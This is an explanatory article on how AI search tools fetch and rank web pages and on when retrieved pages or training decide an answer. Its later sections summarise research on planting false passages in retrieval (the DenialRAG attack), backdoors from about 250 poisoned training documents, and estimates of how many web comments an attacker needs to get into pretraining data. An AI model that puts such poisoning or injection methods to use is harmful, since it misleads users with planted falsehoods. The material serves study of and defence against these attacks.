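# How web search shapes AI answers: manipulation of crawlers, indexes and rankings compared with changes to model weights

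## How does an AI search tool get from a question to an answer with links?

An AI search tool is an assistant or search product that retrieves web pages and uses them to answer a question in prose, usually with links to some of the pages. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot do this when they search the web. Google does it in AI Overviews, the AI summaries shown above its ordinary search results. Every AI search tool is built on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

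The facts in an answer can come from the model's weights or from pages that software fetches after the user asks a question. The weights are numbers inside the model, fixed by training, that store the information the model can use without looking anything up. They are first learned from pretraining data, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, and are the same for everyone who uses that model. When the software fetches a page, it adds the text to the model's input, next to the question. This doesn't change the weights, so the page can affect an answer only if its text is in the input while the model writes.

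Engineers call the fetching route retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, coined the name in 2020 for a system that joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They showed that replacing this copy with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) divides a typical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system into a store of documents, a retriever that finds the relevant passages, and a generator that writes the response. In many deployments, the store is a fixed collection that few people can write to, and the system retrieves from it once per question. An AI search tool replaces that collection with the open web, where anyone can publish, and may retrieve from it several times to answer one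 question.

### Deciding to search

Google's guide for website owners uses the example question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A model that has learned from many gardening pages can answer it from the weights alone. Whether the tool searches anyway depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. OpenAI's *Web search* describes the search tool available to programmers who build on OpenAI's models. The model outputs either an answer or a structured request for a search, and OpenAI's software carries out the request. An older OpenAI interface searches every time.

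The phrasing of a query also affects whether Google shows an AI Overview. Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). An AI Overview appeared for 86.2% of one set of natural questions, but for 76.5% of the same questions cut down to keywords. A model with search switched on can still answer from its weights. In the same study, 56 AI Overviews and 121 answers from Google's Gemini model had no sources. Some of these were failures, and some were answers the model already held in its weights, such as the letters of the English alphabet.

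At this point, the only outsiders who can influence the process are the user and, in a workplace, the administrator, who can turn search off. The tool hasn't added any web pages to the conversation yet, so the owner of a gardening website has no influence.

### Turning one question into several

For the lawn question, Google's model generates a set of related queries that run at the same time, a process the company calls query fan-out. In Google's example, one query is about the best weedkillers, another is about preventing weeds, and a third is "remove weeds without chemicals". According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said on a company podcast that the system retrieves results for each query and then combines them into one answer. So a page on organic gardening that doesn't rank for the original question can still get into the answer through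 the query about avoiding chemicals.

ChatGPT can also search in rounds. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for news on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might start with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after going through the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never typed "CHS-114". The name presumably came from pages that the first query returned, and if so, whoever wrote those pages influenced the second search.

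The search query can also depend on the user. ChatGPT may add a rough location, worked out from the user's internet address, or a saved memory. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones in that city. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues note that such an agent may issue dozens of queries, and that their wording varies from run to run, so no outsider can know it in advance.

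### The index and the programs that fill it

The queries go to an index, a searchable store of pages that a crawler has already visited and copied, rather than to the live web. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* states that if the crawler misses a page, returns to it too rarely or garbles its text, no later stage can recover the missing evidence.

AI companies send out separate programs for separate jobs, and the differences decide where a page can end up. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, divide the work in almost the same way:

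| Job | OpenAI's program | Anthropic's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect text that may go into training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Gather pages for search results | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Open a page because a user's request calls for it | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

Strictly speaking, only the programs in the first two rows are crawlers, which visit pages on their own schedule. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User are fetchers, which visit a page in response to a user's question. Sites can set permissions for search and training separately. For example, a gardening blog can allow OpenAI's search crawler and block its training crawler. Its advice on weeds could then appear in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI would have been told not to train on it. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may visit once and use the copy for both purposes.

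A page can appear in a Google AI Overview only if it is in Google's search index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet, the short extract shown with a result. The site's setting in Google's tool for website owners must also allow it to be included in Google's AI features.

Site owners can therefore influence this stage, mainly through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. The firms that host their sites or carry their traffic can influence it too. OpenAI advises owners to check that these firms are not blocking its search crawler, since such a block keeps a site out even if its owner allows the crawler.

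### Whose index it is

Google and Microsoft each search their own index. Search Engine Land reported that Microsoft's Bing index supplies Web IQ, a service launched in 2026 that sells web results to AI developers. Customers who run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud also get their web results from Bing, according to Microsoft's *Web search*. AWS's *Web Search* describes an index that Amazon has built for the models it hosts. The browser company Brave advertises an independent index of more than 30 billion pages and rents out access to it.

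Anthropic is one of Brave's customers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' legal pages, preserved Anthropic's July 2026 list of subcontractors, which names Brave Search and TurboPuffer under web search. TurboPuffer sells a search database rather than a ready-made copy of the web, so Anthropic may well keep some index of its own alongside Brave's. The existence of Claude-SearchBot also suggests this.

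Perplexity announced an index covering "hundreds of billions" of web pages, according to The American Bazaar. A company with its own index may still use results from another search engine. Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (2025) found Perplexity and Meta on the current customer list of SerpApi, an Austin company that runs Google searches and resells copies of the results.

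ChatGPT has the most complicated mix of search sources. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* says that at launch in 2024, the search feature used outside search providers and material supplied directly by news organizations such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Microsoft remains a supplier. It lists ChatGPT among the products that Web IQ powers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that institutional customers' queries may be sent to Bing without being linked to their identity.

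OpenAI has wanted an index of its own for years. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that access to Google's data would help OpenAI build one and "own our own destiny".

Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's progress toward its own index. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells companies tracking of their visibility in AI answers and so gains if ChatGPT seems to be a separate system, but the evidence is specific. From May 21 to July 21, 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers labeled the origin of each result with one of four values. Rudzki identifies one of them, Labrador, as OpenAI's own index and the other three as outside services that scrape search results. Across the whole investigation, Rudzki counts at least eight outside suppliers, including Yelp, TripAdvisor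 and Web IQ.

A colleague of Rudzki's also picked a website that got no visitors from search and, on certain days, asked only ChatGPT about it. Google's records for the site showed a spike on those days. The test covered only one site, but the spike is hard to explain unless ChatGPT's queries were reaching Google. According to Rudzki, Turley also testified that Google had refused to supply OpenAI. If so, Google's rankings seem to be reaching ChatGPT through scrapers instead.

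For the lawn question, Brave's coverage of gardening sites can affect what Claude finds, and Microsoft's can affect what ChatGPT finds, though the user may never think about either company.

### Ranking the candidates

An index holds far more pages about weeds than a model can take in, so the search system has to rank them. Google uses the ranking systems of its ordinary search engine for this. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT weighs multiple factors meant to favor relevant and reliable information, and that no site is guaranteed a place.

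Microsoft has published more of the mechanics. Older search engines began by matching words. Web IQ begins by matching meanings, with a model that converts any piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training pushes texts with related meanings close together. If *f* is the conversion, *q* the query and *x* a passage from the index, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

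s(q, x) = f(q) · f(x) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

The closer the two vectors are to pointing the same way, the closer the score is to 1. A passage on pulling up dandelions by hand can therefore score well for "remove weeds without chemicals" even though the two share no words. Comparing the query with every passage on the web would take too long, so the system uses an approximate method that finds most of the closest vectors while examining only a fraction of all the vectors. Later steps filter and re-rank the results. Microsoft advertises that 95% of Web IQ's calls finish within about 154 milliseconds.

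A company can rank the same web very differently from one product to another. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources behind Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini for the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Query fan-out is one likely reason, since the products may be running different searches. Whatever the cause, a high rank in Google's ordinary results is a poor guide to which sources its AI products will use.

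Anyone who publishes a page can try to affect its rank. Website owners have done this for decades, a practice called search engine optimization. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of writing or altering web content so that AI search tools retrieve, cite or recommend it. The Microsoft engineers treat such efforts as a constant part of their work, and call the web "adversarial" because its content keeps changing in response to the systems that rank it. Businesses that build on these search services have more direct control. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to as many as 100 websites of their choosing, or exclude up to 100.

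### A snippet, a passage or the whole page

Even when a page ranks high, the model may not see its full text. According to Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, a search service typically returns each result's address, title and snippet, along with the page's text when available. When they collected real Google results for their experiments, about 30% came without the page's text because sites used paywalls or blocked automated copying. For those pages, the model had only the snippet, a sentence or two, to work from.

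Products differ in how they give the model more than a snippet. Amazon's service has a search step, which returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch step, which returns the text of one page. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page from the results and search it for particular words. Microsoft and Brave more often deliver selected passages instead of the whole page. Brave converts each page's code into chunks, ranks them and compiles the best for the model. For the lawn question, the model might receive two paragraphs on dandelions from a long article, but not the opening, where the author mentions being paid by a weedkiller brand.

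The page may also be an old copy. By default, Amazon's service reads stored copies rather than the live site, and if there is no stored copy, the model may answer from the best information it has. OpenAI lets programmers choose between live and stored pages. Speed is a good reason to store pages. Rudzki cites a web survey in which 58% of pages took longer than 0.8 seconds to load.

Before any of this reaches the model, software has to extract plain text from the page's code, and the result can differ from what a visitor sees. Chen and colleagues point out that extraction may pick up text that a browser keeps hidden. A snippet may also come from a description that the site owner wrote for search engines, which need not match the page. Site owners therefore control more of the model's input than visitors can see on the page. On a forum or a wiki, anyone who has added a comment or an edit also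 controls part of that input.

### Reading, writing and linking

The software then places the collected text and the user's question in the model's context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. OpenAI's tool limits this window to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during a search, even if the model can otherwise handle more. Programmers can also set how much of the search results the model gets.

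The model then works in a loop. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, it either sends out more queries at each step or stops and writes its answer from everything gathered so far. With the lawn question, it might find that the advice depends on the type of grass and search again for that. The model's weights affect how it phrases its queries, which passages it draws on and how it fills gaps that no page covers. The finished answer can therefore mix facts from the fetched pages with facts from training, sometimes within a sentence. The outsiders who matter at this stage are the people whose text passed every earlier selection step, whether they run a university's gardening service or left one comment on a forum.

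OpenAI's search tool returns links with its answer, marking the text each citation belongs to and giving the page's title and address. OpenAI requires businesses that show these results to their own users to make the citations visible and clickable. It also warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the page and check.

OpenAI's search tool keeps a list of every address the model consulted, which OpenAI says is often longer than the list of citations shown with the answer. Programmers can request the full list. ChatGPT users see the citations and, in some answers, a "Sources" button that adds other relevant links.

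## When does the web, rather than training, decide the answer?

The web's influence on an answer depends on how often the tool searches and whether the model then relies on the page it finds or on its training. Marketing firms have counted how often ChatGPT searches because their customers want to know whether it is worth competing to be among its sources. Academic researchers have tested what a model does when a passage contradicts something it learned in training.

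### How often ChatGPT searches

OpenAI does not publish the share of ChatGPT prompts that lead to a search. The available estimates come from firms that sell search-marketing services, and they vary widely. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* (2026) gives an estimate from the analytics company Similarweb, and Hospitality Today's *ChatGPT performs a search in nearly one-third of prompts* (2025) gives one from the agency Nectiv. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* (2026) reports another estimate from Semrush, which owns the site that published the article. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* (2026) gives the highest of the four estimates.

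| Firm | Date | Prompts | What the firm counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarweb | May 2026 | US desktop users, all topics | Answers with at least one citation | 6.8% |
| Nectiv | October 2025 | More than 8,500 prompts in nine industries | Prompts with at least one search | 31% |
| Semrush | February 2026 | US users, desktop and mobile | Queries with web search enabled | 34.5% |
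| Graphite | August 2026 | 100 questions comparing products, companies and the like | Answers with a visible search query or list of results | 58% |

Much of the spread comes from what people asked. The clearest evidence is the *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026) by cloro, a company that sells data collected from AI tools. The study gave ChatGPT 50 commercial prompts, such as which project management tool suits a remote team of twenty, and 50 informational ones, such as what a raccoon is, in the same month. ChatGPT searched in 86.5% of the commercial responses and 0.9% of the informational ones. It never searched for questions about history, geography or science.

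By this pattern, ChatGPT would probably answer "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" from its weights, but search the web if the user asked which weedkiller to buy.

Similarweb and Semrush observe real users, whose prompts vary widely. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* (2026), the most common prompts in Semrush's data include "hello" and a request for a text inviting the neighbors to a barbecue. No web page would improve either answer. Graphite's questions all ask for a comparison, so a higher rate is expected. Rates also vary by topic within a single data set. Similarweb found citations in 22.6% of travel answers and 4.8% of education answers.

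Forced search also inflates some figures. Companies that track how often brands appear in AI answers often send ChatGPT the same prompts repeatedly, and some of their tools appear to make it search every time. Graphite tested six prompts for which ChatGPT had shown no sign of searching in 600 ordinary responses. When a popular tracking tool ran those prompts, it recorded a search in all 18 responses. For prompts that never led to a search on their own, forcing one also changed the share of answers naming a given brand by 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 from chance alone. cloro had made the same mistake with its January 2026 figure of 80.5%, which came from a system that switched search on and also used only commercial prompts.

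Changes to ChatGPT itself can also affect how often it uses the web. seoClarity (2026) found that the share of US answers with no citations rose from 28% to 48% in March 2026. Citations became even rarer in April, then returned to near their earlier level in May. The firm attributes these swings to OpenAI because they affected many prompts on the same dates. In autumn 2025, another marketing-software firm, SISTRIX, found that the share of answers to logged-out users that used search fell from above 15% to below 2.5% in two weeks. SISTRIX gave no sample size, according to Search Engine Journal's *SISTRIX Reports Sharp Drop In ChatGPT Web Searches*. Semrush's own measure ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, so any single month's figure soon goes out of date.

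These explanations don't account for the gap between Semrush and Similarweb, which put the share at 34.5% and about 4.5% respectively in February 2026. Both firms were observing real users in the United States, so neither the date nor a hand-picked set of prompts can explain the difference. They may be counting different events. An answer can come from a session with search enabled and still show no link, and Graphite notes that since May 2026 ChatGPT has been able to add links to an answer without showing any sign of a search. The trends also conflict, since Similarweb recorded a rise through the same spring in which seoClarity recorded a collapse.

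OpenAI has released one number that allows a rough check. In April 2025 it announced more than 1 billion web searches in a week, as quoted in Inquirer's *ChatGPT adds shopping help, intensifying Google rivalry* (2025). A few months later, The Independent reported that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Dividing one by the other gives:

1 billion ÷ (7 × 2.5 billion) ≈ 0.057

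That is about six searches for every 100 prompts. ChatGPT probably had fewer prompts in April, which would raise the ratio. But one prompt can trigger several searches (2.17 on average in Nectiv's study), which would lower the share of prompts that trigger any search. The result is much closer to Similarweb's estimate than to Semrush's. On either estimate, ChatGPT produces most of its answers from its weights alone. Web pages can mainly influence answers to questions about what to buy, where to go or what has changed recently.

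### Testing a model against a false passage

When ChatGPT does search, it may find a page that contradicts its training. Researchers create this conflict by first asking a model a factual question with no document and recording the answer, which shows what the weights hold. They then ask again with a passage that gives a different answer. The model may switch to the passage's answer, keep its own or give neither.

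Early results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts their training seemed impossible to reconcile. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models kept the answer from training about 47% of the time, so they followed the passage at most about 53% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues reported that models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how each team made its passages. Longpre's team took real passages and swapped one name for another. If someone replaced the name of the director, Christopher Nolan, in an article about *The Dark Knight* but left in the titles of his earlier films, those titles would still point to him. Xie's team had a language model write new passages in which every detail fitted the false answer. Jeripity Venkata didn't test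 this explanation directly, and models changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024, so the wording of the passages is unlikely to be the only cause.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of 31 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model received either a one-sentence falsehood, such as the wrong capital for a country, or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens built around the same falsehood. The fluent passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

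Length might account for part of this. When the researchers put an unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B, an older model, gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. But in some newer models, unrelated text lowered the rate by as much as 39 percentage points, and only the coherent passage raised it in every model tested.

Repeating a false claim also makes a model more likely to adopt it. In a 2022 experiment by Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It gave the passage's answer 49.4% of the time at the weakest of four levels of contradicting evidence and 73.5% of the time at the strongest.

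Adding ordinary passages doesn't counteract a false one nearly as well. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one false passage in the collection a retrieval system searched, then varied how many passages the model received. The false answer appeared in 87% to 93% of responses from Mistral-7B, another small model, and 83% to 90% from Llama 3.1 8B, regardless of how many clean passages came with the false one.

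### How well the model knows the fact

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, or "regimes". If the model is given only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most. If the model's own answer is also present, for example because it gave that answer earlier in the conversation, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction matters more than either.

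To test this, Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or created something, and estimated how often each subject would have appeared in a model's training data from its Wikipedia page views. The false document was a single, confidently worded sentence naming the wrong person.

When given that sentence with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Claude switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. DeepSeek V3 switched only 53.4% of the time, though it gave neither answer in about a quarter of its responses.

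Fame made the difference in this second version. For each model, Jeripity Venkata fitted an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β log(v + 1)

Here *p* is the probability that the model follows the document, and p / (1 − p) is the odds that it does. *v* is the number of monthly page views, and *a* and β are constants estimated from the data. β was between −0.38 and −0.50, depending on the model. With natural logarithms, the odds fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7. The effect was less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed the document about 95% of the time even for famous subjects.

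In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, 17 of the 31 models relied more on memory for countries that people write about often. The pattern vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models, possibly because they were trained on so much text that it covered even obscure countries well.

Whether a fact can change also seems to matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Passages could shift a model's answer more easily when the fact never changes. Models were hardest to correct on changing facts, for which search is most useful. Augenstein's group found that whether a fact can change predicted a model's response better than the subject's fame did.

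Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect and found none, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. But this was a weak test of Augenstein's result, because a film's director stays the same however often people edit the film's entry.

### A famous film and an obscure one

Two questions from Jeripity Venkata's paper show how these factors combine. Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, one of the best-known films of its decade, and Gus Trikonis directed *Supercock*, which few people have heard of. Suppose that for each film, GPT-5.5 reads a sentence naming the wrong director. The table shows how often it repeated the false name, for the third of questions with the most famous subjects and the third with the most obscure.

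| What GPT-5.5 received | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The false sentence and the question | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Its own earlier answer, then the false sentence | 71.0% | 94.6% |
| The false sentence, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 3.0% | 11.8% |

If GPT-5.5 were given only the false sentence, it would almost certainly get both directors wrong. If it had already answered, it would have a fair chance of keeping Nolan as its answer but would probably drop Trikonis. On obscure subjects, it switched about 17 times for every time it kept its answer, compared with about 2.4 times on famous ones.

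The obscure column needs careful interpretation, though, because GPT-5.5 got only 62% of the 450 questions right without a document. For a film like *Supercock*, it may have had no correct answer, in which case the false sentence supplied a missing answer rather than replacing a correct one.

A real search would widen the gap between the two films. An index holds a huge number of pages that name Nolan, so a search would normally return a false page about *The Dark Knight* alongside accurate ones. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models, given conflicting passages, preferred the one that matched their training. For *Supercock*, the model has less training knowledge to counter a false page, and that page could be one of very few on the subject, a situation known as a data void.

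Augenstein's group collected real web pages that a system might retrieve when checking a claim, and found that such contradictions with what the model had learned were rare. Models also followed these pages more often than earlier experiments with artificial passages had suggested. So most retrieved pages probably confirm what the model learned or add to it.

### Telling the model which source to use

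The last row of the table shows how much the instructions in the prompt can change the results. Jeripity Venkata repeated 100 of the questions with all five models in the study. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

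In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) got a much less reassuring result from GPT-5.2. They too told the model to rely on its own knowledge, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched what the model had consistently said before. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for a different answer.

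One example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model might have learned that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact carved them. A plausible passage would credit the gravity of Mars instead, and an implausible one would credit a dance party. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the fall to 33.7% shows how easily a passage can displace what the model learned, not that GPT-5.2 was wrong two-thirds of the time.

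This difference in the passages probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random from the right category, and some were absurd. One made an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE the father of the US senator Rand Paul. A model told to use its own knowledge may reject a claim like that but still accept a well-argued false one. The studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt included the warning about errors.

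The weights can also interfere when a model is told to use only a supplied passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower in Sun and colleagues' test when the passage was implausible than when it matched what the model already knew. This is the more relevant test for AI search tools, which retrieve pages for the model to use. Even if a retrieved page determines the answer in most conflicts, the weights can still determine it in some.

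Small changes in wording can matter as much as an explicit instruction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". In one model, Qwen3-14B, switching between the two changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. A percentage from a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

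### Whether stronger models hold out better

Larger models tend to rely more on what they learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between a model's size and how often it gave the memorized answer (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). But the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, raised the use of memory by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 points in Alibaba's Qwen3.

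Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a more deliberate kind of contradiction on eight models. In their approach, called DenialRAG, the planted passage names the correct answer and dismisses it as a mistake. Designers of earlier attacks had generally avoided mentioning the correct answer because they thought it might lead the model to recall what it had learned in training. The researchers used 300 questions that the system answered correctly before they added the passage, and gave the model five retrieved passages at a time. They measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the answer does what the attacker wanted, which here meant including the false answer.

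DenialRAG succeeded 83.5% of the time on average against four cheaper models and 53.2% against four that the researchers class as frontier models. The success rate of an older method, which presents the correct answer as out of date, fell much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%.

The researchers suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training, but can't check a claim that something has changed since then. This seems right, if incomplete. A model can't learn about later events from any amount of training data, and rejecting every update would defeat the purpose of searching.

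Newer models weren't always harder to mislead. DenialRAG worked 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on the later GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. The claim of newer information worked about 79% of the time on GPT-5.5, roughly double DenialRAG's rate. All these rates could be somewhat too high, because any response containing the false answer was counted as a success, even if it rejected that answer.

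### The choice inside the model

Lou and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where it settles on the page or on its memory. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers recorded the activations for a question on its own, and again for the same question after a false passage. They did this for many questions and found the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a single direction, *v*:

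v = average for the question alone − average for the passage and question

They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it was reading a new question with a false passage:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activation, *h′* is the altered one, and α sets the size of the change. A positive α moves the model toward its memory and a negative α toward the passage. Values in between can produce mixed or hesitant answers.

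The team tried this on four small open models. On one standard set of questions, pushing Google's Gemma 2 9B toward memory raised the share of memorized answers from 32.8% to 80.9%. Pushing it toward the passage raised its use of the passage from 52.6% to 65.4%. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the push toward memory raised the share of memorized answers from 46.5% to 54.6%. Pushing in directions made from random splits of the data had almost no effect, so the choice of direction mattered.

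A developer can therefore adjust the balance between page and memory inside the model, without changing either the page or the facts stored in the weights. Lou and colleagues applied the direction they had found with simple factual conflicts, such as false statements about capitals, to harder tasks, including answering questions from retrieved documents and recalling details from long conversations. Pushing the models toward the supplied text improved their use of it in these tasks too.

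## Is it easier to change what a model retrieves than what it learned?

For most outsiders, it is easier to change what a model retrieves than what it learned. The right page can change an AI search tool's answer within a day if the tool retrieves it, as a BBC reporter showed by publishing one with false information. To change the weights, an outsider has to publish text that a developer later collects, keeps and trains on, and the effect has to last through all later training.

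Attackers still have reasons to target the weights. A tool answers from them when it doesn't search, and a falsehood in them is harder to find and remove. Governments that control their country's media seem to have already changed what models learn, perhaps without intending to.

### Getting a comment into the training data

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on someone else's website would end up in pretraining data. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the comment's chances of passing each of three stages. The researchers replaced existing comments with their own text in pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and posted nothing on real websites.

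The page first needs a comment section, and 3.4% of the 181,857 pages the researchers scanned had comments. Next, software reduces the page to plain text, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained after this step. Finally, the page has to pass the developer's filters. Rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, a test for English 40.4% of those, and a quality-scoring program 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of pages.

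P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts, or one in 750, would therefore succeed. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Advertisements did worse than comments. The team found no text ads among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code.

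These odds apply only to the filters that the Allen Institute for AI built for Dolma 3, its open training set. Large AI companies run their own crawlers and may filter more or less strictly.

### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many malicious documents must enter a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger phrase is in the model's input. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing the trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data.

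With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

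Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own estimate:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

An attacker choosing pages at random would therefore have to try commenting on about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the training set. The researchers estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting software.

The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, because 96.6% of the 190,000 pages have no comment section. Only the last two stages apply to posted comments, so the calculation is 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055). Only about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account, so an attacker who didn't create accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Moderators and most spam protection would raise the number of pages further, but the estimate leaves them out because the team did not test live sites.

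A bigger problem with combining the two results is the difference in text length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text as 250 documents, and may not be enough to create the backdoor.

Some developers might also remove the gibberish by accident if they use a newer way of preparing training data, in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, whereas claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

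Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting pages they control into a training set, not the number of documents. The company also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

### Backdoors and beliefs

Someone who wants ChatGPT to recommend a particular weedkiller would gain little from a backdoor, because customers won't type the trigger. ChatGPT has to give the recommendation in answer to ordinary questions, so the planted text competes with everything else in the training data about weedkillers. Souly and colleagues' trigger was a string that ordinary text would rarely contain, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model learned about it. This may partly explain why so few documents were enough to create the backdoor.

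A backdoor is better suited to sabotage. In Anthropic's example, someone puts a trigger on a website so that a model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves a page from that site.

In a separate test of beliefs, Graf and colleagues pretrained five small models on web text that included comments favoring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They then trained the models further on example conversations that contained no planted text, a stage called instruction tuning.

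The table shows how many percentage points the comments added to this score when they made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, compared with a clean model of the same size. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model size (parameters) | Effect before instruction tuning | Effect after | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 72% |
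| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 75% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 96% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 86% |

Before instruction tuning, the comments had about the same effect on models of every size. Afterwards, little of that effect remained in the two largest models. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, so the few points that remained could be due to chance.

This took much more text than the backdoor did. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is about 52 million tokens, or a million comments of the length used in the HALFLIFE estimate. With a hundredth of that amount, the effect in that model was 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 after.

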